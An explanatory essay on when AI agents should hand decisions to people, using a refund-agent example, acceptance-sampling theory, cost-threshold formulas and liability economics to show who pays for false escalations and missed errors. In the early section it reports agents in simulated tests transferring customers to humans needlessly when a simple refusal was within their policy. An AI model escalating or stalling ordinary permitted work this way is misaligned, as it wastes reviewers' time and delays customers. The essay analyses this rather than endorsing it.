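# Who bears the cost of false escalations and missed errors in agent deployments

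## When an AI agent should stop and ask, and who decides

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through other software. It plans a step, takes it, checks the result and repeats until the task is done or it needs a person. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, order spare parts and move money. At each step, the agent either goes ahead or hands the matter to a person, which is called an escalation. For example, an agent escalates when it asks a user to allow a deletion, or when it transfers a chat to a support clerk.

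Escalation can go wrong in two ways. A false escalation occurs when a correct action is escalated although it could have gone ahead. A missed error is a wrong action that takes effect because no check stopped it. Factories that inspect goods by sample face the same two risks, called producer's risk and consumer's risk respectively.

### A refund agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it takes judgement that fixed rules handle badly. Suppose an online shop connects an agent to its order records and payment account. A customer returns a $60 jacket on time and the warehouse scans it in. The agent has everything it needs to issue the refund, but it passes the case to a support clerk, who approves the refund unchanged the next morning. This is a false escalation, because the agent would have made the same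 refund without help. The clerk spent a few minutes on the case, and the customer waited overnight.

Another customer buys three items for $180 and returns one worth $60. The agent refunds the full $180, no rule blocks the payment, and nobody reviews it. That is a missed error, and it costs the shop $120. Missed errors can also cost the customer money, as when the agent refuses a refund the shop owes.

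In tests with simulated customers, agents sometimes hand conversations over to a human needlessly. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a shopper wants a price difference as a gift card instead of through PayPal. The agent replies that the exchange has already gone through and the payment method can no longer be changed, then transfers the shopper to a human. In *XYEval* (2026), a passenger demands compensation for a flight already flown and asks for a supervisor. The agent notes in its reasoning that the policy rules out a refund, but transfers the passenger anyway. In both conversations the right action was to refuse, which the agent could have done by itself. If a company wants every customer who insists on a human to get one, however, the airline transfer would not be an error.

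### The escalation threshold

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) reduce the choice to one comparison. The agent estimates the probability that its action is right. It escalates if the estimate is below a set level, called the escalation threshold, and otherwise acts. A higher threshold therefore means more escalations.

Where it should sit depends on two prices. An escalation always costs the review cost, meaning people's time and the delay. Acting costs nothing if the action is right and the error cost if it is wrong. An agent that is right with probability p should therefore escalate when (1 − p) × error cost is greater than the review cost, which is the same as

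p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost).

The cost ratio is the error cost divided by the review cost. If a clerk's review of a case costs $4 and a mistaken refund costs $40, the ratio is 10 and the best threshold is 90%. The threshold falls to 20% for a $5 refund and rises to 99% for a $400 refund. Sending only refunds above a set amount to a person is a crude version of this calculation.

The formula assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate and the reviewer is never wrong. An overconfident agent acts in cases it should hand over, so its effective threshold is lower than the one set. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a version for fallible reviewers that starts from the reviewer's reliability instead of 100%. With a clerk who is right 95% of the time, the 90% threshold above drops to 85%, because escalating prevents fewer errors.

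A made-up day at the shop shows why reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. The agent handles 1,000 requests. It is 99% sure of its action on 700 of them, 90% sure on 200 and 60% sure on 100. Its estimates are accurate, so 7, 20 and 40 of these actions are wrong, respectively. The example assumes for now that the clerks stop every wrong refund they see.

| Threshold | Escalations | False escalations | Missed errors |
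|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 27 |
| 95% | 300 | 240 | 7 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 933 | 0 |

The agent can only rank its actions by how sure it is, and the threshold sets how sure it must be to act without asking. Raising the threshold to catch 20 more wrong refunds also escalates 180 correct ones, because the agent's estimate doesn't separate the wrong refunds from the correct ones in that group.

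At $4 a review and $40 an error, the 80% and 95% rows both cost $1,480. At 80% the shop spends $400 on clerks and loses $1,080 to errors, while at 95% it spends $1,200 on clerks and loses $280 to errors. A manager who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer either, but the clerks and whoever covers the bad refunds do.

Only a better signal reduces both kinds of error. Suppose the shop gives the agent the warehouse's scanning records, and the 300 less certain requests now separate into a group of 220 with 4 errors and a group of 80 with 56. At the 80% threshold, false escalations fall from 60 to 24, missed errors fall from 27 to 11, and the bill falls to $760.

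The number of missed errors depends on the clerks as much as on the agent. The clerks' catch rate is the share of wrong actions sent to them for review that they stop. If it falls from 100% to 50%, missed errors in the 95% row of the table rise from 7 to 37, and the shop still pays for 300 reviews.

### Five layers

An agent's threshold for stopping to ask results from several layers of settings and habits, which different people control. Hardly anyone sets it directly as a number such as 90%.

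Training is the first influence on when an agent stops to ask. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that it puts Claude into ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith count both needless check-ins on simple tasks and severe or irreversible harm as faults. Trained models differ widely in when they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalates half the time when its accuracy is about 53%, while GPT-5-nano does so at 91%.

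Vendors also set defaults for when an agent stops to ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, hands the conversation to a person by default when a customer seems frustrated or keeps asking for help, according to Intercom's *Optimizing Fin AI Agent for customer escalation and interaction*. Suppliers of the tools an agent uses set defaults too. Under the rules in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, the payments company holds any refund an agent creates until a person approves it, provided the agent identifies itself with a credential marked as an agent's. The request expires if nobody approves it within 14 days, so a false escalation can leave a refund unpaid.

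A vendor can also change a default after the sale. On 24 February 2026, Intercom announced in *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* that Fin would more reliably follow customers' existing instructions not to escalate. From that day, Fin was less likely to escalate for companies with such instructions, without any action on their part.

The IT administrator's policy is the third layer. On Stripe, only administrators can initially edit the approval rules, and they can delete the refund rule or limit it to refunds above a set amount. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests a baseline that lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and sets stricter approval for financial transactions.

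Operations, the managers and staff who run the process, add rules about the work itself. The head of customer service might let the agent pay refunds of up to $100 for returns and pass larger ones to a person. OpenAI advises having a person oversee large refunds until confidence in the agent grows, and take over when the agent has repeatedly failed to understand the customer. Companies that use Fin can write these rules either as triggers based on data or as instructions in ordinary language.

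The reviewer, who answers the escalation, comes last. If the reviewer approves requests without examining them, the escalation only adds delay. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Some systems let a reviewer permanently approve a type of action, so that similar actions skip review. AWS calls this a useful escape valve for routine work, but it means that a refund in November can go through without review because of an approval given in March.

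One of these layers can override another, so their effects don't average out. If Stripe's rule holds a refund, the refund waits however sure the model was. If a manager has written "don't escalate", the model may keep a case that its training would have led it to hand over. The resulting threshold for escalation may be one that nobody chose and quite possibly nobody knows.

### Four parties

| Party | What it sees | What it pays for day to day |
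|---|---|---|
| Vendor: supplies the agent and its defaults | Usage across many customers, little of any one customer's process | Lost sales and reputation |
| IT: installs, secures and administers the agent | Permissions, system logs, security alerts | Outages, breaches and administration |
| Operations: runs the process, including the reviewers | The queue, the refund totals, the complaints | Reviewers' time and mistaken refunds |
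| Affected party: a customer or other outsider | Only their own case | Waiting, or a wrong result |

Contracts and law can change the last column, but the middle one is harder to change. Anthropic acknowledges that when the traffic it receives suggests an agent is running alone, people may still review the agent's work at a later stage that the company cannot observe. In *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, Panigrahi (2026) writes that suppliers aim for a product that generalises across customers and IT aims for uptime and security, and argues that operations should be responsible for the threshold. Panigrahi is chief operating officer of Grid Raster, which sells software to manufacturers.

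### Which error shows

Escalations are immediately visible as a queue and as delay. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where customer-service workers supervised an AI system in August 2024. Of 11,069 chats that the system handled, 35% finished with no escalation. In 44.1% a monitoring algorithm flagged the problem as beyond the system's ability (a technical escalation), in 8.6% it detected a frustrated customer (an emotional escalation), and in 12.3% the worker stepped in first. Compared with similar chats that workers handled alone, technical escalations took 19.1% longer and emotional ones 40.8% longer. The system is old by now and the rates will have changed, but companies can still count escalations easily. These counts record what triggered each hand-over, not whether it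 was necessary. To find the false escalations, somebody has to check what the reviewers did with them.

A missed error leaves no such trace. The $180 refund looks like any other in the shop's books, and the customer, who is best placed to report it, has just gained $120. In *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli, 2013), diners received about $3 or $12 too much change, and 128 of 192 kept it. In *Groceries delivered by mistake*, a similar experiment with a supermarket, the customers who reported the error took 10.53 hours on average to do so. Customers whom the agent has underpaid have every reason to report it, so the shop will probably hear about errors that hurt its customers well before those that hurt the shop, and it will never hear about some of the latter. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial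 transactions as irreversible, so late discovery matters more with money than with most things an agent handles.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records 22 failures of this kind over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that Wu built and runs. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic check passed. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. The records cover only one system with one operator. They also include only failures that somebody eventually found, so the true delays are probably longer.

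In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failures by older open-weight models in simulated airline and retail service. Only 66 contained a verified step that put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the task, often by handing it to a human, and those handoffs would show up in the queue of escalated tasks.

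Panigrahi goes further and argues that neither failure is immediately visible. On a factory floor, too many alerts lead operators to approve them without reading them, and the harm appears later as scrap or downtime. The argument is fair for reviewers, whose inattention is hard to see, but less convincing for escalations, which anyone can count in the queue. A manager who judges the agent by this week's figures will see most of the extra review work that a high threshold creates, but few of the errors that a low one misses.

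The shop still has to pick a row of the table. Two rows each cost $1,480, one mostly in clerks' time and the other mostly in bad refunds. Who pays for each kind of error, and who should set the threshold?

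## The two risks in acceptance sampling, applied to agents

Factories had the shop's problem long before software did. A company that buys parts by the thousand can't afford to check them all, but if it checks none, faulty ones end up in its products. The usual compromise is acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and uses the result to decide what happens to the whole lot. Statisticians in the Bell telephone system developed the method in the 1920s. The US military later used it on bullets, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook.

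### How a sampling plan works

A simple plan consists of two numbers. The sample size, n, is how many pieces the inspector checks. The allowable defect number, c, is the most that can be defective for the lot to pass. Dodge and Romig (1941) set out the procedure behind Bell's plans in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*. If the sample has more than c defective pieces, inspectors check every remaining piece in the lot and repair or replace the defective ones.

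A good lot can produce an unlucky sample and a bad lot a lucky one. How often this happens depends on d, the lot's true defect rate. For a lot much larger than the sample, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k pieces out of n. If the plan allows no defects, this shrinks to (1 − d)ⁿ, the chance that n pieces in a row are good. Plotting P(pass) against d gives the operating characteristic curve. It starts at 100% for a flawless lot and slopes down as the lot gets worse. Ideally it would be a cliff, with every lot on the good side passing and every lot on the bad side failing, but that takes inspection of every piece, as *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains. Larger samples only make the slope steeper.

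The buyer and seller care about different parts of the curve, and NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes two quality levels that determine it. The acceptable quality level is the baseline for the seller's work. A lot at this level should nearly always pass, and the chance that it fails is the producer's risk. The lot tolerance is the defect rate that the buyer wants protection from. A lot with this defect rate should rarely pass, and the chance that it does is the consumer's risk.

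In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) defines the acceptable quality level as the defect rate at which lots pass 95% of the time, and warns that people often mistake it for a ceiling on the defects they will receive. If a plan checks five pieces and allows no defects, lots with 1% defects pass 95% of the time, so the plan's acceptable quality level is 1%. Lots with 10% defects still pass 59% of the time.

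### Dodge and Romig's example

Dodge and Romig work through a case with lots of 1,000 pieces, a lot tolerance of 3% and a consumer's risk of 10%. The factory's process normally produces 0.45% defective pieces. For each value of c there is one sample size at which a lot with 30 defective pieces passes 10% of the time, so all the plans below protect the buyer equally well against such a lot.

| Sample size n | Defects allowed c | Producer's risk | Pieces inspected per lot, on average |
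|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 0.287 | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 0.109 | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 0.042 | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 0.016 | 223 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.001 | 325 |

Producer's risk here is the chance that a lot from the process running as usual fails on its sample and goes to full inspection. The last column is calculated from this risk. Inspectors always check the n pieces in the sample, and they also check the other 1,000 − n if the lot fails. For the plan with n = 170 and c = 2, the producer's risk is 0.042, so they check an average of 170 + 0.042 × 830, or about 205 pieces.

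The plan in the top row samples only 75 pieces and allows no defects. A normal lot fails it 28.7% of the time, and inspectors must then check the other 925 pieces. The plan sends nearly seven times as many normal lots to full inspection as the 170-piece plan and gives the buyer no extra protection at the 3% tolerance. A zero-tolerance rule based on little evidence mostly creates work. In the shop's case, the warehouse's scanning records provided more evidence for each decision, as the larger sample does here.

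Choosing the two points also fixes the pass rates between them. Under the 170-piece plan, about three in four lots with 1% defects pass, and so do about one in three with 2%. A buyer who hears only that the consumer's risk is 10% won't know this. The 10% is a convention. Dodge and Romig call it the value "found most useful in practice", while Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, calls the choice largely arbitrary.

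### Batches of agent output

tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), a blog post by Tian Pan, applies the method to agents. A lot becomes a run of similar work from one process, such as a day's 500 summaries of support tickets. The company decides what error rate it can live with for each kind of work. The post's examples are 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. A person checks a random sample, and if it contains too many errors, people review the rest of the batch and audit the process's recent output. Producer's risk turns into wasted escalation, and consumer's risk into errors that escape.

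The proposal is a clear improvement on current practice. Many teams review whatever looks risky or happens to be on their screen, so they can't say what share of errors gets through or notice if that share doubles. The post cites research on popular open-source projects in which 61% of the code changes proposed by agents had no recorded review.

Refunds show the limits of the method. For a lot of 500, the post suggests a sample of about 50. Suppose 5 of the 500 refunds are wrong, which is ten times the suggested rate. A random sample of 50 will miss all five 59% of the time, and rarer errors are even more likely to be missed. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who had little patience with sampling tables, calculates in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, that inspectors would have to check 80,000 pieces to measure a defect rate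 of 1 in 5,000 with a standard error of 25%.

Deming's more serious objection is that if each piece has the same independent chance of being defective, the sample gives no information about the rest of the lot. Lots with three defects in the sample have, on average, as many defects in the remainder as lots with none in the sample. Tossing a coin to choose which lots to inspect fully would work as well and cost less. Hald accepts the premise but draws a milder conclusion. If every lot came from the normal process, the factory should accept them all without inspection. Sampling is worth its cost because it catches outliers, which are lots made while something had gone wrong.

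An agent can produce outliers when the vendor replaces the model, or when the shop changes its returns policy and nobody updates the agent's instructions. Intercom's change to how Fin follows "don't escalate" instructions could have produced one overnight. A daily random sample of refunds would pick up a large shift within days, particularly if someone plots the results on a control chart, a running graph with limits calculated from the process's own past output. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, recommends such charts because they hold down the combined loss from adjusting a process that was fine and leaving alone one that needed adjusting. These mistakes correspond to the false escalation and the missed error, but concern the whole process rather than a single case. The chart can't identify individual wrong refunds.

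### From lots to single actions

Escalation does have to pick out that refund, and for single actions Deming's own inspection rule fits better than the sampling tables do.

Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of taking a finished product apart because a defective part got into it. Replacing a defective part costs k, whenever somebody finds it. Inspecting every part then costs k₁ + d × k per part on average, and inspecting none costs d × (k₂ + k). The replacement cost is on both sides and cancels, which leaves a simple test. Inspection is cheaper when

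d > k₁ ÷ k₂.

The factory should inspect everything if the defect rate is above that ratio, and nothing if it is below. One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every incoming circuit at 30 cents each. The engineer in charge told Deming that he had no need of statistical quality control because he inspected everything. One or two circuits in 10,000 were faulty, and replacing a faulty one later cost $30. The break-even defect rate was 1%, and the actual rate was 0.015%. Testing cost the company 29.6 cents more per circuit than not testing. With 60 circuits in a set, that came to $17.76, almost a tenth of the cost of making a television.

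The rule applies to the average of a steady supply. Deming adds that if each lot arrived with a label showing its defect rate, the buyer could apply the rule lot by lot and get the lowest possible cost. Circuit lots carry no such label. An agent's estimate of how likely its action is to be right serves as an unreliable label for a lot of one item.

If the agent is right with probability p, the defect rate of its one-piece lot is 1 − p. The review cost replaces k₁ and the error cost replaces k₂, so Deming's test becomes 1 − p > review cost ÷ error cost. The agent therefore escalates when p is below the familiar threshold of 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has an expected cost as low, provided that the agent's estimates are accurate. A higher threshold costs the shop more because each additional action sent to a clerk carries an expected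 loss smaller than the price of the review. The shop also pays more if it lowers the threshold, since the additional actions that go ahead each carry an expected loss larger than that price.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also show that overconfidence lowers an agent's effective threshold by exactly the size of its bias. If an agent overstates its confidence by five percentage points and its threshold is 99%, it acts whenever its true probability of being right is above 94%. At 94%, about one action in 17 is wrong, compared with one in 100 at 99%.

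Near the break-even point, the choice of whether to inspect has little effect on total cost, so Deming would inspect everything to gather information quickly. A shop with a new agent could reasonably check all its borderline refunds for the same reason.

### Costs or quality levels

Deming's rule and the threshold are both based on costs, whereas the sampling tables start from a chosen quality level, so using the tables can be expensive. In Deming's example, 2% of the subassemblies a company buys are defective. Testing one costs $24 and replacing a defective one at final inspection costs $780, so the break-even defect rate is 3.1% and the company should test none of them. Military Standard 105D, the best-known set of sampling tables, takes no account of costs, and the plan it recommends here would double the company's total cost.

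Hald, who was far more sympathetic to sampling, also regarded fixing the two risks without reference to costs as a last resort. Dodge and Romig do better than the military standard on this point because they look for the least inspection that delivers a given level of protection, but they still leave the buyer to decide how much protection is worth having. A company that tells its vendor "no more than 0.1% wrong refunds" has likewise named a quality level, but the cost ratio that would justify it is unknown.

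One weakness of Deming's rule is that it needs a stable process. Papadakis, a quality supervisor in manufacturing, stresses that the rule assumes continuous monitoring by control charts and no batches from times when the process was out of control. When Papadakis tested the rule against several factory cases, practice agreed with it, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. But several of the factories had to keep inspecting everything indefinitely because the improvement that was supposed to make inspection unnecessary did not come. Similarly, a company that promises to loosen its agent's approvals once the agent has proved itself may find that the expected improvement does not come.

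For unpredictable supplies, Deming falls back on a rule by Joyce Orsini. Under this rule, a company inspects everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, the company checks 200 pieces and screens the rest of the lot if even one is defective. The shop's $40 mistake costs exactly ten times as much as its $4 review, so it falls at the bottom of the middle range. The shop could sensibly add a weekly check of 200 refunds that the agent paid without asking, because the threshold depends on the agent's estimate of its own reliability and the check would test that estimate.

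### Reviewers who miss errors

Dodge and Romig state that their theory assumes inspection "never overlooks a defect". This may be close enough to true when a gauge is used to check a metal part, but Deming doubted that it held for paperwork. In a bank example from William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company, checkers find only half of the errors in transactions, or two in three at best.

When inspectors overlook errors, full inspection no longer removes every defect from a rejected lot, and the sample looks better than it is. Suppose inspectors using the 170-piece plan find half of the defects in the sample. A lot at the 3% tolerance then looks like a lot with 1.5% defects and passes about half the time, rather than the 10% listed in the table. If they find only 13.6%, a catch rate from experimental work on human reviewers, the lot passes about 97% of the time. The buyer then has almost no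 protection, even though the paperwork still lists a consumer's risk of 10%.

The threshold formula needs the same correction. Call the catch rate h. If the agent acts, the expected loss is (1 − p) × error cost, as before. If it escalates, somebody pays for the review and the error still gets through with probability 1 − h, so the expected loss is review cost + (1 − h) × (1 − p) × error cost. Escalating is cheaper when

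p < 1 − review cost ÷ (h × error cost).

A reviewer who catches half of the errors saves half as much per review, so asking for a review makes sense only when an error is twice as likely. At the bank, a check cost 25 cents and an error that surfaced later cost $500, which puts the break-even rate at 1 in 2,000. About 1 transaction in 1,000 was wrong, so Deming recommended checking them all. But his calculation assumes perfect checkers. If checkers find only half of the errors, the break-even rate rises to 1 in 1,000, which matches the bank's error rate, so checking every transaction saves nothing overall. Deming's remedy was to have two people each do the work without seeing the other's results, and have a machine compare the answers.

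The corrected formula accounts for only one kind of reviewer error, approving wrong actions. The version in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* also counts the harm when a reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one, so it lowers the threshold further. The right version depends on the job. A clerk who clicks "approve" out of habit will rarely change a correct refund, but one who recalculates every refund will sometimes get a correct one wrong.

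If the catch rate h falls to the review cost divided by the error cost, the threshold reaches zero and the agent should never ask for review. At $4 a review and $40 an error, that happens at a catch rate of 10%. At 13.6%, the best threshold has dropped from 90% to about 26%, so the agent should go ahead even with some refunds that are more likely wrong than right. Managers would be right to reject this policy and fix the review instead.

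### Ten thousand actions

In a larger example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are wrong. A gate (the model, rules or both that decide what to escalate) flags 90% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. It therefore escalates 670 actions, of which 180 are wrong and 490 are right.

The gate stops 490 of the 9,800 correct actions, so its false escalation rate, the counterpart of producer's risk, is 5%. But those 490 make up 73% of the 670 escalations that reviewers have to answer. A vendor can truthfully advertise the 5% rate even when reviewers are right to complain that most requests are pointless. This happens because wrong actions are rare, so even a small percentage of the correct ones can outnumber them in the queue.

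With a perfect reviewer, the only missed errors are the 20 wrong actions that the gate failed to flag. If the reviewer's catch rate is 13.6%, about 156 of the 180 flagged errors also get through, for a total of about 176. The missed error rate, the counterpart of consumer's risk, rises from 10% to 88% even though the gate is the same.

Suppose a review costs $4 and an error costs $400. The total bill under three policies is then as follows.

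| Policy | Escalations | Bill with a perfect reviewer | Bill at a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Escalate what the gate flags | 670 | $10,680 | about $72,900 |
| Escalate everything | 10,000 | $40,000 | about $109,100 |

The top and bottom rows are Deming's two options. With perfect reviewers, the break-even error rate is 1%. The agent's error rate is 2%, so reviewing everything halves the total cost. With the poor reviewers, the break-even rate is about 7.4%, so reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing. A company that responds to a scare by requiring approval for every action may end up in the bottom right corner, paying $40,000 for reviews that prevent about $11,000 of damage. The gate costs less than both of Deming's options in either column because it sorts the actions first. About 27% of the actions it flags are wrong,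 compared with 0.2% of the rest.

The best threshold falls from 0.99 with a perfect reviewer to about 0.93 at the lower catch rate. The change makes no difference for this gate because the gate sorts actions into only two groups, which are right 73% and 99.8% of the time, and both thresholds lie between those rates. An agent with finer estimates would stop asking about actions it considers 93% to 99% likely to be right.

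Improving the reviewers does far more than moving the threshold. At a 13.6% catch rate, even a gate that flagged all 200 wrong actions and nothing else would cut the bill by only about $3,000. Raising the catch rate to 50% with the existing gate would cut it by about $26,000. The formula also assumes that h stays constant however many requests a reviewer handles, which is a strong assumption when the queue holds 670 requests, most of them unnecessary.

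### Whose risk it is

The word "producer" can mislead when the method is used outside a factory. A buyer of parts can return a rejected lot for the seller to sort, so the seller has a direct interest in having good lots accepted. Dodge and Romig considered it immaterial who did the sorting, because they expected the consumer to bear the cost eventually. Their consumer could also be a department in the same company, such as an assembly department using parts that the previous department had made.

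An agent's vendor resembles the producer because the vendor's model chooses the actions. But when the agent stops, a clerk at the shop that bought it does the inspection. A false escalation therefore takes up the buyer's staff time directly, rather than reaching the buyer through a higher price, and the vendor may never learn of it. Under the military tables, producer and consumer were supposed to agree on the acceptable quality level before the first delivery. An agent's escalation threshold sets both risks at once, and whoever controls it can change it without the other party's agreement.

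The formula adds the cost of the clerk's time to the cost of the mistake as if one person paid for both, and the result depends heavily on the figure used for the mistake. If a wrong action costs $800 instead of $400, the threshold rises from 99% to 99.5%, which halves the risk at which the agent should stop and ask. Deming held that "no dollar-value" can be put on a customer's unhappiness over a defective item and the business lost because of it. A shop can get its review cost from the payroll, but if it counts only the money it wrongly paid out as the cost of a mistake, it will set its threshold too low.

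## How a threshold moves when the party setting it pays only part of the cost

A shop owner who pays the clerks and covers every bad refund has good reason to choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. In a larger company, the clerks' wages and the refunds may come from different budgets, the vendor is a separate business, and customers bear some of the losses. Whoever sets the threshold then has reason to weigh only part of the cost.

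The formula needs one small change to allow for this. Let a be what a party itself pays for each escalation, and b what it pays for each missed error. With these in place of the full review cost and error cost, the party prefers escalation when

p < 1 − a ÷ b.

Paying only part of the cost changes the threshold a party prefers only if its share of the review cost differs from its share of the error cost. A department that pays half of each prefers the same threshold as someone who pays all of both. A party that pays a larger share of the error cost prefers a threshold that is too high, which sends too many cases to review, and a party that pays a larger share of the review cost prefers one that is too low, which sends too few.

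### Five parties and one agent

The numbers here are illustrative. As before, a review costs $4 and an error $400. If operations pays for everything, it prefers a threshold of 0.99. Suppose customers absorb three quarters of each error, perhaps because they don't notice that a refund was too small. An error then costs operations only $100, and its preferred threshold falls to 0.96. When the agent is 97% sure, the expected damage from acting is $12, but only $3 of that falls on operations, so operations saves money by skipping the $4 review.

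The IT department takes the blame for incidents but pays little of the cost of reviews. If an escalation costs the department $0.40 in administration and an error costs it $100 in trouble, it prefers a confidence threshold of 0.996, below which the agent escalates.

The vendor's preference depends on its contract. Suppose it charges $0.99 for each case the agent finishes without a person, and each error costs it $8 in credits and lost goodwill. It loses the fee when the agent escalates, so it prefers a threshold of about 0.88. A vendor that is liable for errors but loses nothing when the agent escalates prefers a threshold of 1, so the agent escalates every action it isn't certain about.

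To see how these preferences change the total bill, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions. It is 99.8% sure of 8,000 of them, 99.3% sure of 1,000, 97% sure of 600, 90% sure of 300 and 60% sure of 100. Suppose also that its estimates are accurate and that reviewers stop every error they see. The last column counts the full cost of reviews and errors, whoever pays it, and leaves out the vendor's fee because the shop keeps whatever the vendor loses.

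| Who sets the threshold | a | b | Threshold | Escalations | Missed errors | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, paying everything | $4 | $400 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 23 | $13,200 |
| Operations, with customers absorbing three quarters of errors | $4 | $100 | 0.96 | 400 | 41 | $18,000 |
| IT | $0.40 | $100 | 0.996 | 2,000 | 16 | $14,400 |
| Vendor that loses a fee | $0.99 | $8 | 0.88 | 100 | 71 | $28,800 |
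| Vendor liable for errors | $0 | $400 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | $40,000 |

The party that moves the threshold gains far less than the others lose. Operations saves $600 by choosing a threshold of 0.96 instead of 0.99, but this costs customers another $5,400. The vendor that loses a fee gains about $500 by choosing 0.88, but the total cost rises by $15,600.

Vendor incentives can therefore push the threshold too low or too high, and correcting one problem can create the other. If the vendor with the $0.99 fee also had to pay the full $400 for every error, its preferred threshold would rise from 0.88 to 0.9975, which is too high. It would choose the best value, 0.99, only if each error cost it $99.

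Poor reviewing widens the gap. At the 13.6% catch rate used earlier, the best threshold is only about 0.93. But if a reviewer's approval shifts the blame for an error from IT to the reviewer, IT gets the full benefit of every escalation whether or not the reviewer catches anything, so it still prefers 0.996. The liable vendor also has no reason to lower its threshold, since it pays nothing for the wasted reviews.

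### Making someone pay for the errors

An obvious remedy is to make whoever controls the threshold pay for the harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the economic theory behind this idea. Someone whose activity can hurt others spends x on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, q(x). The accident does harm h, so the expected total cost to society is

x + q(x) × h.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm whenever it causes an accident. Its expected cost then equals society's, so it chooses the best level of care. It takes too little care if damages are lower than the harm, and too much if they are higher.

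An agent takes care mainly by sending cases to reviewers. Shavell's result depends on the injurer paying for its own care, but a vendor doesn't pay for reviews when the shop employs the reviewers. In the table above, full liability gives operations the right incentive, but it leads a vendor with no review costs to escalate everything.

Splitting the liability doesn't solve this. If the vendor and the shop each owe $200 per error, the shop prefers a threshold of 0.98 and the vendor still prefers 1. Shavell shows more generally that two injurers who act independently and share strict liability can't both have the right incentive, because each would need to face the whole loss to have it. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi, in *The Economics of Tort Law*, stress that liability cannot give every party to an accident perfectly efficient incentives, so lawmakers have to choose among second-best rules.

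A negligence rule comes closer. Injurers pay only if they took less care than the court's standard requires. Suppose the standard is a threshold of 0.99 and operations pays for the reviews. At 0.99, operations spends $4,000 on reviews and owes nothing for the 23 remaining errors. At 0.96, it would save $2,400 on reviews but owe $16,400 for 41 errors, so it complies. The rule also discourages two parties from both being careless, since each faces the full loss if the other has met its standard.

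The rule is hard for a court to apply, because the court must know what reviews and errors cost and how reliable the agent is. Shavell points out that if courts sometimes misjudge how careful someone was, people take more care than the standard requires, to be safe. With agents, that would mean more false escalations. A negligence rule also gives injurers too little reason to limit how much of the activity they do. The 23 remaining errors do $9,200 of damage that the careful company doesn't pay for, so the company will tend to give the agent more work than it would if it paid.

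In practice, several things make b smaller than the harm, even where the law makes somebody liable. Many errors never come to light. If victims discover only a quarter of the $400 errors, the expected payment is $100 per error and operations' threshold returns to 0.96. Shavell's solution is to divide the harm by the chance of having to pay, which gives damages of $1,600 for each error discovered. A company also can't pay out more than it owns. If a start-up with $100,000 in assets supplies an agent that could do $1 million of damage, the start-up has at most a tenth of the loss at stake. One response is to hold a second party liable as well, as when employers answer for their employees. Shavell's reasons are that the second party may know more about the risk and may have more money to lose.

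Reputation can replace liability if buyers can see how risky each product is. If they know only the average risk, a careful company can't charge more than a careless one, and without liability neither has a reason to take care. Buyers of agents are probably closer to knowing only the average. A shop that tries two agents for a week will see every escalation but few of the missed errors, so the vendor whose threshold produces fewer escalations may well look better.

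This leaves open which party should pay. In early work on accident law, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi favoured the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply. Shavell notes that this idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, with one fixed precaution. Mistaken refunds rarely meet that condition, because the vendor can improve the agent's estimates, the manager can change the threshold and the clerk can read the request more carefully. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, ask instead who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That test suits a threshold better, because choosing one requires that comparison.

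### Fines that make banks report everything

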